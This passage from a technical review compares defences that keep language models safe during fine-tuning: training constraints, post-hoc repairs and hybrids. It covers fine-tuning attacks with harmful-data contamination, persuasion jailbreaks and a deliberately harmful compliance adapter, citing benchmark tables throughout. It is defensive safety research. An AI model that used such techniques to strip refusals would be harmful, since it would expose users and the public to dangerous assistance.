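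The two-parameter task loss used earlier can illustrate this if its minimum moves from (1, 1) to (1, −1) and the safety loss is 50x₂². At (0, 0) the task gradient g is (−1, 0), so the first step changes only x₁ and looks safe, because the safety loss depends only on x₂. But the Hessian times the gradient, Hg, is (−2, −1), so x₂ soon starts to move, by about −½t² after training time t.

| Training time t | x₂ | Safety loss | Fourth-power prediction, 12.5t⁴ |
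|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.0045 | 0.0010 | 0.0013 |
| 0.2 | −0.0165 | 0.0136 | 0.0200 |
| 0.4 | −0.0550 | 0.1513 | 0.3200 |

The safety loss grows about 13-fold with one doubling and about 11-fold with the next, a little less than the fourth-power law predicts, because higher-order terms slow the drift. If the first step had already moved x₂, the loss would have grown only about fourfold per doubling, but from a higher starting level. With fourth-power growth, a model could look safe for a while before its refusals fail quickly.

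### What the proof and the experiments establish

The proof assumes that the aligned model already gives the ideal distribution of answers, although Springer and colleagues show that a weaker assumption is enough. It also assumes smooth loss functions and plain gradient descent with tiny steps, and it covers only an initial period of unspecified length. Springer and colleagues call the loss of safety inevitable, but their result applies only to tasks that meet the condition. They did not measure the curvature coupling for any task because the calculation is too expensive for large models.

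The proof also doesn't establish fourth-power growth, because its quadratic formula for the safety loss has an error that grows with the cube of the update's length. Early in training that length is proportional to t, so the proof gives a lower bound of γ²t⁴/8 minus a term of order t³. For small t the subtracted term can be larger, which makes the bound negative. The cubic term vanishes if the first step has exactly no effect on the safe answers, but other terms of order t⁴ remain and can cancel some or all of the loss. The two-parameter example avoids the problem because its safety loss is exactly quadratic.

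The experiments support parts of the condition. Springer and colleagues estimated F from 100 safe answers and found that a few directions dominate. A matrix built from 100 examples has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, so some concentration was guaranteed. *When Safety Routing Breaks* offers a more useful comparison, using 100 examples each of refusals and science questions. In a model without safety training, the strongest directions accounted for 49% of the measured sensitivity for refusals and 27% for science questions.

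Springer and colleagues also fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and measured how far each finished update moved along F's sensitive directions. After full fine-tuning, this overlap was mostly larger for the more damaging datasets, but it did not reveal the damage from 100 Alpaca examples, which raised Llama-3.2-3B's harmfulness from 1.11 to 3.70 on the 1-to-5 scale. With LoRA, the overlap did not clearly track harmfulness. LoRA training on 100 mathematics problems or on dialogue summaries left Llama's harmfulness at 1.10, so training on harmless data does not always reduce safety. Neither experiment measured how fast safety declined or tested a defence.

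### What can still drift under a built-in projector

The drift theorem applies to training that can move freely in any direction. Initial orthogonality restricts only the first step, whereas GuardSpace applies its projector at every step. In the two-parameter example, fixing x₂ at 0 would keep the safety loss at zero however large the task loss's gradient along x₂. If the null space is exact, GuardSpace's guarantee holds for updates of any size, so the fine-tuned model does not have to stay close to the aligned one.

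Springer and colleagues argue that F changes during training, so its sensitive directions rotate and the projector has to be updated to match. This is plausible, but they do not prove that rotation harms a constrained model. In their appendix, rotation appears only as a correction that weakens the predicted drift, and the fourth-power law holds only if the curvature coupling is stronger.

Measurements show that sensitivity changes during fine-tuning. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples multiplied one last-layer matrix's sensitivity for refusals by 11.2, but its sensitivity for science questions by only 1.2. Sensitivity for refusals fell in the middle layers. A method that chooses weights by their sensitivity at the start, as WSR-Tune does, might overlook some that matter later. However, the paper measures sensitivity by the squared gradients of sample refusals,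 which tend to grow when refusals become less probable, so the increase may result from the loss of safety rather than cause it.

*Anchoring Refusal Direction* (Du, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tracked the refusal direction, the difference between a layer's average activations on harmful and harmless instructions, while training three models for ten epochs (passes over the data). The direction kept moving away from where it started. It moved fastest in the first epoch, and it moved a long way in the layers near the output.

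These models were trained without a constraint. Du and colleagues then penalised changes in the training examples' activations along the original refusal direction, which reduced the drift and made the models safer. A constraint fixed at the start can slow the changes that would make it outdated. A penalty weight of 0.1 or 0.2 usually did not reduce task performance, but a weight of 1 or 2 did. Their improved version applies the penalty strongly at first and then returns to ordinary training.

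A model fine-tuned with GuardSpace can still drift as the update grows, because GuardSpace's null space is probably only approximate and its sample of prompts is incomplete. The drift can also build up from layer to layer. On an unsampled prompt, a change in one layer's output alters the next layer's input, but the provider built that layer's projector from unaltered inputs. If each of 32 layers changed its output by 1% and the changes added up, the total change would be 32%.

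Zhang and colleagues measured attack success on HEx-PHI over eight epochs of training. It stayed near its lowest level throughout with the fixed projector, but rose above 20% after six or seven epochs without it. This is the most direct evidence that a fixed constraint can last through a training run. But the unprotected model was also fairly safe for the first five epochs, so only the last two or three test the projector. A comparison with a projector rebuilt after every epoch would show whether the fixed one had become less effective.

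### Recomputing and correcting during training

SafeGrad computes a new safety gradient at every step, so its filter would work no matter how much the training path curved, provided the gradients were exact and training used very small steps of plain gradient descent. In practice the steps are larger, and each one leaves an error proportional to the square of the learning rate. Halving the learning rate cuts the error per step to a quarter but doubles the number of steps needed to cover the same distance, so the total error halves.

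Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SPARD*, correct the weights after each task step:

1. Take an ordinary training step on the customer's data.
2. At the new weights, compute the loss ℓ on a harmful request with a safe answer, and the gradient g_s of that loss.
3. If ℓ is at most τ (0.2 in the experiments), leave the weights alone. Otherwise subtract αg_s, where α = min((ℓ − τ)/‖g_s‖², η_s).

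The first expression for α gives the shortest move that would bring the safety loss down to τ if the loss were linear. The cap η_s, which Chen and colleagues set to the learning rate of 0.00005, prevents very large corrections. When the cap applies, the correction is an ordinary training step on safety data. If ℓ is 0.5, the cap applies unless the gradient's length exceeds about 77. In one experiment, removing the cap lowered average attack success from 9.45% to 5.03% but also lowered task accuracy from 85.77% to 81.92%.

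In the main experiments, Chen and colleagues trained adapters on mathematics problems and added harmful examples equal to 10% of the task data. They counted an attack as successful if GPT-4o-mini graded the answer above 2 on the 1-to-5 scale. The table shows averages over four sources of harmful examples. Each cell gives the attack success rate and then GSM8K accuracy, both in per cent.

| Method | Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
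|---|---|---|
| Aligned model | 19.0 / 77.7 | 30.6 / 62.3 |
| LoRA | 87.9 / 86.8 | 91.4 / 72.3 |
| 3% safety examples mixed in | 73.6 / 86.3 | 82.0 / 72.2 |
| SafeGrad | 30.2 / 85.7 | 71.8 / 64.3 |
| SPARD | 9.5 / 85.8 | 12.1 / 71.2 |

SPARD made both models safer than they were before fine-tuning, so it must have taught them new refusals as well as preserving old ones. It had the same number of safety examples as the mixing method but could use one after every task step. It also chose examples that resembled the customer's data without being too similar to one another. When the examples were chosen at random instead, attacks on Qwen succeeded 15.9% of the time. The safety examples, harmful training examples and test prompts all came from the same four collections, which probably made the test easier. Chen and colleagues did not test a version with a constraint fixed at the start, so these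 results do not show how much recomputing helped.

*SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) provides that comparison for models that organisations fine-tune on one subject after another. Before the first subject, SafeAnchor uses gradients from 500 safety examples to find about eight sensitive directions among each layer's adapter parameters. During training, it removes most or all of the task gradient along these directions and penalises changes in the model's answers to the safety examples. After each subject, it recomputes the directions and merges them with the old ones. If refusals have fallen by more than 5%, it also retrains the model briefly on a mixture of safety and task data.

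The table shows Llama-2-7B-Chat's safety after fine-tuning on each subject. The score averages refusals of harmful requests, truthfulness and freedom from social bias, so higher is better. The aligned model scored 91.4 before fine-tuning.

| Method | Medicine | Law | Programming | Finance | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| Safety examples mixed in | 82.5 | 73.8 | 64.8 | 57.2 | 50.9 |
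| SafeGrad | 84.1 | 76.2 | 67.4 | 60.5 | 54.3 |
| SafeAnchor | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

When Guo and colleagues kept the original directions for the first three subjects, the final score was 80.1 instead of 85.2. This version still achieved 88% of SafeAnchor's improvement over LoRA. The fixed directions may not account for all of that improvement, since the penalty and the retraining were presumably still active. SafeAnchor also keeps its directions fixed within each subject, for about 900 training steps, so the experiment supports updating a constraint between jobs more than updating it during one.

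The sensitive directions moved during training. The average cosine between the original model's directions and those of the model after fine-tuning on three subjects was 0.82, compared with 0.006 for random subspaces. If a single safety direction turned that far, blocking the old direction would still let through about 57% of a change along the new one. The true movement may be larger, because SafeAnchor merges old directions into each new set, which makes successive sets more alike.

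Some of the paper's numbers are hard to reconcile. SafeAnchor retrains when refusals fall below 86.83, and Guo and colleagues report that retraining always brought refusals back above that level, yet the average final score is 85.2. The threshold is meant to apply to refusals alone, but Guo and colleagues calculate it as 95% of 91.4, the aligned model's combined score.

Recomputing the constraint can also weaken protection, because the new constraint is based on a model that earlier training may already have damaged. This may be why recomputing made Chavan and colleagues' models lose some of their older abilities. SafeAnchor limits this risk by retaining old directions, but its penalty compares the model with its state after the previous subject rather than with the original aligned model, so the reference for each subject includes any safety loss from earlier ones.

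### Whether repair avoids the problem

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* requires a model to stay inside its safety basin throughout training, not only at the end, and notes that checking this during training takes a lot of computation. A provider that releases only the finished model has less reason to care whether the model left the basin along the way. In the two-parameter example, setting x₂ to zero after training removes the whole safety loss, whatever path training took.

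Post-hoc repair can also rely on outdated directions. Safe LoRA and CSULoRA evaluate the finished update using the alignment difference V, which is fixed before the customer's training. If that training changes which directions matter for refusals, V does not reflect the change, and a stronger repair along the wrong directions may reduce task performance without restoring safety.

An incomplete repair is more harmful when a model is fine-tuned repeatedly. Suppose each round adds an unsafe change of size 4 and the repair removes three-quarters of that change. One round leaves a change of 1, which may be too small to make the model unsafe, but three rounds leave a change of 3 if the remainders add up.

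Guo and colleagues applied Safe LoRA after each of the first three subjects. Llama-2's final safety score was 61.3, compared with 43.6 for plain LoRA and 91.4 for the aligned model. The repairs therefore recovered 37% of the lost safety, and they kept 80% of the improvement on the tasks. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, Safe LoRA ended at 57.6 and plain LoRA at 39.2. Guo and colleagues give no scores for Safe LoRA after the first and second subjects. They also do not say how they chose its threshold, so better settings might have preserved more safety.

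In theory, a fixed null-space projector P continues to protect the sampled prompts over several rounds of fine-tuning. If P is exact and the provider reuses it each time, no round's update changes the layer outputs on those prompts, so the combined update doesn't either. Rebuilding P from the same prompts would give the same projector, because their activations would not have changed. Zhang and colleagues tested GuardSpace only on single fine-tuning jobs, so it is unknown whether the protection lasts over several rounds with an approximate null space and prompts outside the sample.

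## Which approach keeps more safety and more of the task gain

To compare training-time constraints with post-hoc repairs, researchers have to run both on the same models, data and test prompts, which they rarely do. In *SafeTuneBed*, Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla (2025) surveyed 24 defences published in about a year. For over 60% of them, the inventors used a combination of datasets that nobody else did.

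Three papers compare both approaches, and each introduces the method that performs best in its comparison. A fourth, from the National Research Council Canada, proposes no method of its own but tests only one repair, Safe LoRA.

| Run by | Models | Task data | Harmful share | Safety judge | Own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (Jilin, KAUST, Oxford) | Llama-2-7B, Qwen-2-7B, Gemma-2-9B | SST-2, AG News, GSM8K | 0–20% | Beaver-Dam-7B, a classifier | GuardSpace |
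| Kim and colleagues (Yonsei) | Six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, 3B to 13B | Mainly GSM8K and MATH, a harder mathematics set | 0% | Refusal phrases | WSR-Tune |
| *Jailbreak to Protect* (KAIST) | Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen3-4B | SST-2, AG News, GSM8K | 0–100% | Beaver-Dam-7B | Buffer-and-Reinforce |
| Vishnubhotla and colleagues (NRC Canada) | Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B | GSM8K, Science10k, ARC, BoolQ | 0% | Llama Guard 3 | None |

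### GuardSpace against AsFT and Safe LoRA

Zhang and colleagues compared two constraints, AsFT and GuardSpace, with Safe LoRA. The table shows their runs on 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful. Each cell gives the harmful score, then task accuracy, both in per cent.

| Model and task | Aligned | LoRA | Safe LoRA | AsFT | GuardSpace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, SST-2 | 2.4 / 28.9 | 48.0 / 94.5 | 11.2 / 89.2 | 6.0 / 93.3 | 1.2 / 95.6 |
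| Llama-2-7B, AG News | 2.4 / 64.7 | 17.6 / 84.3 | 5.6 / 81.2 | 4.0 / 84.3 | 2.4 / 85.6 |
| Llama-2-7B, GSM8K | 2.4 / 13.8 | 56.0 / 23.8 | 36.0 / 23.6 | 14.4 / 26.0 | 3.6 / 28.0 |
| Qwen-2-7B, GSM8K | 4.8 / 49.0 | 30.0 / 66.4 | 10.4 / 50.4 | 7.2 / 63.4 | 3.2 / 65.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B, GSM8K | 2.0 / 77.2 | 50.0 / 69.8 | 6.0 / 77.0 | 4.8 / 74.2 | 2.8 / 70.2 |

In every row of the table, the two methods that constrain training, GuardSpace and AsFT, are safer than Safe LoRA, which repairs the weights afterwards. The difference in task performance is largest on Qwen-2, where ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy by 17.4 points. GuardSpace kept 94% of that gain, AsFT 83% and Safe LoRA 8%.

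Safe LoRA's settings may explain its poor result on Qwen-2. Zhang and colleagues projected 40 layers in every model. If they counted each adapted matrix as a layer, as Hsu and colleagues do, they projected 40 of the 56 layers in Qwen-2. Hsu and colleagues had changed only 7 of 64 layers to repair a Llama-2 model trained on dialogues with the same share of harmful data.

Fine-tuning lowered Gemma's accuracy from 77.2% to 69.8%, so there was no task gain to keep. Accuracy with Safe LoRA was 77.0%, which suggests that it undid most of the training, while GuardSpace did not prevent the drop in accuracy. Mixing safety examples into the training data matched GuardSpace's harmful score of 2.8% and left accuracy at 76.2%.

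Zhang and colleagues also varied the share of harmful examples for Llama-2 and GSM8K:

| Harmful share | LoRA | Safe LoRA | AsFT | GuardSpace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.8 / 24.6 | 8.8 / 24.6 | 2.4 / 23.2 | 2.8 / 26.0 |
| 5% | 40.8 / 27.2 | 22.8 / 22.6 | 7.2 / 24.2 | 1.2 / 28.6 |
| 10% | 56.0 / 23.8 | 36.0 / 23.6 | 14.4 / 26.0 | 3.6 / 28.0 |
| 15% | 34.0 / 22.4 | 33.2 / 24.2 | 15.8 / 23.2 | 2.8 / 22.4 |
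| 20% | 60.0 / 24.6 | 40.8 / 24.0 | 20.8 / 24.8 | 2.4 / 24.4 |

GuardSpace's harmful score stays below 4% at every contamination level, while AsFT's and Safe LoRA's rise. Its accuracy advantage disappears at 15% and 20% contamination. The scores are also noisy. Plain LoRA's harmful score falls by 22 points between 10% and 15% contamination and then rises by 26, although more harmful data should not make a model safer.

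On clean data, Safe LoRA's figures are identical to plain LoRA's. This suggests that no layer was projected in that run, despite the stated setting of 40, so the first row does not measure how well the repair works on clean data.

Some of the results for the methods compared with GuardSpace probably come from an earlier paper. The figures for plain LoRA and AsFT on both AG News and GSM8K match, to the decimal place, those that Yang and colleagues published for AsFT. If Zhang and colleagues reused them, different teams tested GuardSpace and the other methods, and the team that developed AsFT measured its lead over Safe LoRA. GuardSpace's higher adapter rank may also have helped its accuracy.

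### WSR-Tune against five other methods

Kim and colleagues ran their jailbreak test on six models fine-tuned on harmless data, which was MATH for the two Llama-3 models and GSM8K for the other four. The table gives the average jailbreak success rate followed by task accuracy, both in per cent. RESTA and Safe Delta repair the weights after fine-tuning, while AsFT, WSR-Tune and Kim and colleagues' version of SN-Tune constrain the training.

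| Model | Full fine-tuning | RESTA | Safe Delta | AsFT | SN-Tune | WSR-Tune |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 20.8 / 41.2 | 10.6 / 36.9 | 5.6 / 19.8 | 5.3 / 19.7 | 27.2 / 39.0 | 6.9 / 39.0 |
| Llama-2-13B | 10.0 / 45.9 | 10.3 / 44.2 | 1.0 / 28.4 | 0.9 / 28.4 | 29.0 / 48.2 | 1.4 / 49.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.7 / 21.5 | 8.1 / 20.6 | 6.5 / 6.5 | 7.1 / 7.8 | 21.8 / 19.4 | 6.4 / 22.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.3 / 12.1 | 6.7 / 10.6 | 4.6 / 1.2 | 3.4 / 5.7 | 54.4 / 13.6 | 5.6 / 13.7 |
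| Qwen-2.5-7B | 3.6 / 67.3 | 1.8 / 66.9 | 3.8 / 66.9 | 3.7 / 71.6 | 37.6 / 69.5 | 2.7 / 70.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5.4 / 69.8 | 4.6 / 57.9 | 4.5 / 64.4 | 4.8 / 36.6 | 36.9 / 74.4 | 5.0 / 70.8 |

The safety ranking varies by model. Among these methods, AsFT is the safest on three models, WSR-Tune on Llama-3.2-3B, RESTA on Qwen-2.5 and Safe Delta on Gemma. RESTA leaves Llama-2-13B slightly less safe than it is with no defence.

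On Llama-2-7B, WSR-Tune was almost as safe as AsFT and Safe Delta and kept much more of the task gain. It scored 39.0% accuracy, against 41.2% for full fine-tuning, while AsFT and Safe Delta both ended just under 20%. Ponkshe et al. and Djuhera et al. measured 20% to 23% for the same model before any fine-tuning, so AsFT and Safe Delta lost most or all of the gain.

AsFT's loss in task performance is hard to read from the table because AsFT trained an adapter, while the reference column shows full training. On Llama-2-7B, a plain adapter reached only 36.2%, so part of AsFT's shortfall comes from using an adapter. On Llama-3.1-8B, a plain adapter scored 25.3%, twice as much as full training, so AsFT lost about 20 points relative to a plain adapter, compared with 6 relative to full training.

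Every model was less safe with SN-Tune than with no defence. Kim and colleagues describe SN-Tune as freezing safety neurons, which make up at most 1% of the parameters. Freezing so few weights should barely change training, so the jump from 9.3% to 54.4% on Llama-3.1-8B suggests that the SN-Tune models differed in some other way, perhaps in the safety training they received before the task.

These averages also depend heavily on one attack, PAP, which rewrites requests as persuasive appeals. After full fine-tuning, PAP succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B 33.1% of the time, compared with 4.0% for PAIR and 0% for AutoDAN, both automated attacks. The model refused every request in its original wording. The experiment therefore measures resistance to disguised requests far more than the loss of ordinary refusals.

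Kim and colleagues rank the methods by adding the reduction in jailbreak success to the change in accuracy, both relative to full fine-tuning. WSR-Tune has the highest total on all six models, though sometimes by a small margin. On Llama-3.1-8B it scores 5.24, against 4.96 for Lisa, a training constraint that alternates between safety examples and the customer's data and penalises drift between the two. Lisa would rank first if each point of safety counted twice, with 10.72 to WSR-Tune's 8.90.

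### The same comparison with adapters only

In a fairer test from the same paper, Kim and colleagues ran Safe LoRA, SaLoRA and their own WSR-LoRA with the same rank, target matrices and learning rate.

| Model | LoRA | Safe LoRA (repair) | SaLoRA (constraint) | WSR-LoRA (constraint) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 25.9 / 36.2 | 8.3 / 31.1 | 30.8 / 38.7 | 7.4 / 33.5 |
| Llama-2-13B | 21.6 / 48.6 | 3.6 / 42.3 | 17.8 / 38.4 | 3.0 / 44.8 |
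| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.2 / 24.8 | 6.3 / 23.0 | 9.4 / 22.4 | 6.8 / 25.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.8 / 25.3 | 3.9 / 22.0 | 6.6 / 23.2 | 4.2 / 24.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 3.1 / 71.2 | 3.2 / 73.7 | 4.4 / 70.7 | 3.0 / 73.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 12.9 / 70.7 | 4.9 / 69.3 | 11.3 / 68.2 | 5.2 / 70.8 |

Safe LoRA and WSR-LoRA are about equally safe. Each is safer on three models, and their averages are 5.0% and 4.9%. WSR-LoRA is more accurate on five of the six, by 1.8 points on average. The two-parameter example predicts this pattern, but WSR-LoRA's special initialisation could also be responsible, because the adapters that Safe LoRA repaired had the usual initialisation. Kim and colleagues did not repair an adapter that had WSR-LoRA's initialisation.

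The gap was much larger when they started from the Llama-3.1-8B base model and did the safety training themselves. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, jailbreak success was nearly the same with Safe LoRA (10.3%) and WSR-LoRA (10.4%), but accuracy was 48.4% with Safe LoRA and 59.3% with WSR-LoRA. On AG News with Llama-2-7B, neither method had a clear advantage. Compared with a plain adapter, Safe LoRA lowered jailbreak success from 7.5% to 5.7%, but it also lowered accuracy from 92.8% to 83.2%. WSR-LoRA preserved accuracy (93.3%), but its jailbreak success rate was 8.0%, no better than the plain adapter's.

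In Kim and colleagues' experiments, SaLoRA is less safe than Safe LoRA on every model and less safe than plain LoRA on four. SaLoRA constrains the training and Safe LoRA repairs the weights afterwards, so a constraint does not always keep a model safer than a repair does. Kim and colleagues used clean data, so the harmful examples in Zhang and colleagues' failed reproduction cannot be the only reason that SaLoRA does badly outside its inventors' experiments.

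### AsFT and Safe LoRA as the harmful share rises

*Jailbreak to Protect* gives the most useful comparison of AsFT with Safe LoRA, because its researchers invented neither method and repeated the main runs with three random seeds. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct after training on GSM8K. Each cell gives the harmful score and then accuracy, except that a dataset with only harmful examples has no task accuracy to report.

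| Harmful share | Plain LoRA | AsFT | Safe LoRA | Buffer-and-Reinforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33.0 / 70.6 | 21.1 / 67.0 | 20.0 / 75.1 | 8.7 / 76.0 |
| 10% | 75.2 / 69.0 | 26.7 / 68.4 | 26.6 / 73.3 | 8.1 / 76.6 |
| 30% | 79.1 / 67.4 | 29.6 / 68.9 | 31.7 / 73.4 | 8.7 / 75.8 |
| 50% | 80.7 / 67.3 | 32.2 / 69.3 | 41.6 / 73.1 | 8.2 / 75.2 |
| 100% | 81.0 | 34.1 | 53.2 | 8.8 |

Up to 10% contamination, AsFT and Safe LoRA are equally safe. AsFT's harmful score is 9 points lower than Safe LoRA's at 50% contamination and 19 points lower at 100%. Scores varied by no more than 1.5 points across seeds in these comparisons, so the gaps are unlikely to be due to chance. A fixed repair threshold may let through more harm when the update contains more of it, whereas AsFT's penalty grows as the update moves further from the allowed directions.

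Increasing the amount of data had the opposite effect. With 10% of the examples harmful throughout, going from 500 to 2,500 examples raised AsFT's harmful score from 23.7% to 33.2%, but Safe LoRA's only from 21.7% to 27.6%.

Safe LoRA is 4 to 8 points more accurate in the table, but this probably does not mean it kept more of a task gain. It is more accurate than plain LoRA even on clean data. A method that mainly weakens an update can improve accuracy if the full update hurts the model, as it did with Gemma in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. A row for the aligned model would settle the question, but the main tables do not have one.

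Results on classification tasks were mixed. With 10% harmful data, AsFT's accuracy on SST-2 was 94.7%, close to plain LoRA's 95.8%, while Safe LoRA's fell to 86.8%. But AsFT's harmful score was 56.4%, against 22.2% for Safe LoRA. On AG News, AsFT was better on both measures, with a harmful score of 24.0% against Safe LoRA's 31.8%, and accuracy of 81.0% against 79.8%.

Results on Qwen3-4B are less reliable. The paper lists a harmful score of 14.2% and an accuracy of 56.8% for Safe LoRA, but these don't match its averages over the three models. The scores for the individual models average 16.0% and 69.5%, while the paper lists averages of 20.7% and 79.4%.

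### Prevention and repair in one method

*Jailbreak to Protect* introduces Buffer-and-Reinforce, which combines the two approaches. The provider trains two adapters in advance, one that makes the model comply with harmful requests and one that restores refusals. It attaches the harmful adapter and keeps it frozen while training the customer's adapter. Because the model already answers harmful requests, harmful examples in the customer's data cause little further change. The provider then removes the harmful adapter, takes out most of the safety adapter's overlap with the customer's adapter, and averages the two.

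Removing components one at a time shows what prevention and repair each contribute. These runs used GSM8K with 10% harmful data.

| Harmful adapter attached during training | Safety adapter merged afterwards | Harmful score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 75.2 | 68.4 |
| Yes | No | 18.0 | 75.4 |
| No | Yes, plain merge | 9.6 | 67.3 |
| Yes | Yes, plain merge | 4.7 | 74.0 |
| No | Yes, overlap removed | 21.8 | 56.6 |
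| Yes | Yes, overlap removed | 8.4 | 77.5 |

Repair alone gives a lower harmful score than prevention alone, but also lower accuracy. Combining the two does better than repair alone on both measures. Removing the overlap between the safety adapter and the customer's adapter helps accuracy only if the customer's adapter was protected during training. Otherwise, the procedure treats harmful changes as part of the customer's task and keeps the safety adapter from undoing them.

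The repair has an advantage over prevention because it uses thousands of the provider's own safety examples. The final merge also halves the customer's update, which may restore some refusals by itself. Testing the halved update without the safety adapter would measure that effect.

### What SafeTuneBed adds

Hossain and colleagues built their toolkit to run defences under identical conditions. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on seven datasets with 0%, 5% or 30% harmful examples. They list Safe LoRA among the methods they ran, but discuss results only for plain LoRA, Lisa and Vaccine (which hardens the model before fine-tuning). Their discussion therefore does not compare constraints with repairs.

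Harmful examples in the training data can reverse which method is safer. On clean data, attacks succeeded up to 39% of the time against models trained with Lisa, compared with 12% to 25% for plain LoRA and Vaccine. After training on Alpaca with 30% harmful examples, the rate was 18.6% for Lisa and 38.5% for both others. Zhang and colleagues' GSM8K results show the same reversal. On clean data, the version of Lisa that starts from the aligned model had a harmful score of 14.4%, compared with 8.8% for plain LoRA. With 20% harmful data, the scores were 23.6% for Lisa and 60.0% for plain LoRA.

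Hossain and colleagues measured general knowledge and conversational ability, which hardly changed, but they did not measure accuracy on the fine-tuning tasks. A method could therefore block most of the customer's training and still look harmless in their results.

### Safe LoRA when accuracy decides the settings

A customer would normally choose the version of a model that performs best on the task. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used that rule to compare Safe LoRA with plain LoRA. For every model, they tried two adapter ranks, two choices of layers and up to five passes over harmless data. They then picked the most accurate plain LoRA version, and both the most accurate and the safest Safe LoRA versions. Llama Guard 3 judged the answers to 1,840 harmful questions. Each cell gives the harmful score, then accuracy.

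| Model and task | Aligned | LoRA | Safe LoRA, most accurate | Safe LoRA, safest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1B, GSM8K | 9.39 / 9.70 | 11.23 / 35.78 | 7.23 / 32.68 | 5.74 / 31.08 |
| Llama-8B, GSM8K | 5.11 / 45.94 | 6.93 / 68.46 | 3.18 / 67.78 | 2.50 / 49.73 |
| Qwen-4B, GSM8K | 27.01 / 57.70 | 8.46 / 72.78 | 6.94 / 79.08 | 6.59 / 78.09 |
| Qwen-8B, GSM8K | 6.80 / 44.43 | 7.03 / 76.80 | 5.86 / 81.58 | 5.11 / 70.96 |
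| Llama-1B, Science10k | 9.39 / 26.13 | 10.76 / 55.40 | 8.27 / 47.40 | 5.98 / 46.33 |
| Llama-8B, Science10k | 5.11 / 48.07 | 3.62 / 74.07 | 6.72 / 69.93 | 3.29 / 67.73 |
| Qwen-4B, Science10k | 27.01 / 29.47 | 14.15 / 75.27 | 8.31 / 76.80 | 8.31 / 76.80 |
| Qwen-8B, Science10k | 6.80 / 23.73 | 5.71 / 77.73 | 9.74 / 75.93 | 6.57 / 67.80 |

For Llama-8B on GSM8K, a paper could honestly report very different results for Safe LoRA, depending on which version it chose. The most accurate version kept 97% of the task gain and lowered the harmful score from 6.93% to 3.18%. The safest version lowered the score by only another 0.68 points and kept 17% of the gain.

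On Science10k, a set of science questions with worked reasoning, the most accurate version of Safe LoRA for Qwen-8B had a harmful score of 9.74%, compared with 5.71% for plain LoRA, and was 1.8 points less accurate. The most accurate version for Llama-8B was also less safe than plain LoRA on the same data. Across all 16 combinations of model and task, the most accurate version of Safe LoRA was safer than plain LoRA in 11 and less safe in 5, though one of those differences was only 0.03 points.

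These reversals may be due at least partly to training length rather than the projection. Harmfulness generally rose during the first two passes over the data and then fell, and the two methods could reach their best accuracy after different numbers of passes. Applying Safe LoRA to the exact adapter in the LoRA column would isolate the projection's effect. The table also has no plain LoRA version chosen for safety, so comparing plain LoRA with the safest Safe LoRA version favours the repair.

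### When the judge mistakes nonsense for harm

Two of the tasks taught the models to answer with one letter or one word, and some models then answered harmful questions the same way. For example, when Vishnubhotla and colleagues asked a Llama-8B model trained on BoolQ how to destroy the evidence of a murder, it answered "FALSE", and Llama Guard marked the answer unsafe. The answer helps nobody commit a crime, but Llama Guard was not meant for conversations like this.

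This can make a repair look far better than it is. After Qwen-4B was trained on ARC, its harmful score was 48.74% with plain LoRA and 5.75% with the most accurate version of Safe LoRA. Much of that difference may come from the model answering in full sentences again rather than from it refusing again. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting perplexity, a measure of how poorly another language model predicts a text, alongside every safety score. High perplexity can be a sign that the answers are incoherent.

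Searching for refusal phrases has the same flaw, because "FALSE" contains none and so would count as a successful attack. Fine-tuning on SST-2 or AG News also trains models to give short labels, and the main results of Zhang and colleagues and of *Jailbreak to Protect* don't include a coherence check. Contaminated data reduce this risk because the harmful examples teach the model to keep writing full answers.

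Judges also give different results on coherent text. Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared Llama Guard, which detects harmful content, with a judge from SORRY-Bench that checks whether the model did what the user asked. After training on Alpaca, the models complied more often than they produced harmful content, because some answers were neither refusals nor harmful. For Llama-1B, harmful content could fall over five passes over the training data while compliance rose.

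The choice of questions can also reverse a conclusion. When the same judge scored both sets of questions, Llama-8B trained on GSM8K was safer than the aligned model on SORRY-Bench but less safe on a set of clearly malicious BeaverTails questions.

Kim and colleagues checked their phrase-based scores with WildGuard, a model that classifies answers as refusals or not. WSR-Tune kept the highest total on both Llama-2 models. But on Llama-2-7B, the benefit of mixing in safety examples shrank from 7.2 points to 2.4, which lowered that method's total from 4.50 to −0.35. The check still counts every answer that is not a refusal as a success for the attacker, including safe answers that help with part of a request.

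### What the results mean when inventors tune the rivals

Researchers usually know how to tune their own method but have less reason to spend time tuning its rivals. In *Jailbreak to Protect*, the researchers searched for good settings for every rival, and the results show how much this can matter. Raising AsFT's penalty weight λ from its default of 1 to 10 lowered the harmful score from 38.0% to 26.0% and raised accuracy from 63.5% to 68.3%. Raising Lisa's penalty from 1 to 10 cut the harmful score from 55.8% to 26.8% without lowering accuracy. Kim and colleagues list a penalty of 1 for both AsFT and Lisa, and Zhang and colleagues list the same value for AsFT.

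Three of the papers report results for Gemma-2-9B on GSM8K, so the same methods can be compared across laboratories. The first two columns give harmful scores after training with 10% harmful data, and the last column gives jailbreak success after training on harmless data. The second number in each cell is accuracy.

| Method | Zhang and colleagues | *Jailbreak to Protect* | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
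| Plain LoRA | 50.0 / 69.8 | 59.1 / 80.0 | 12.9 / 70.7 |
| Safe LoRA | 6.0 / 77.0 | 7.8 / 78.8 | 4.9 / 69.3 |
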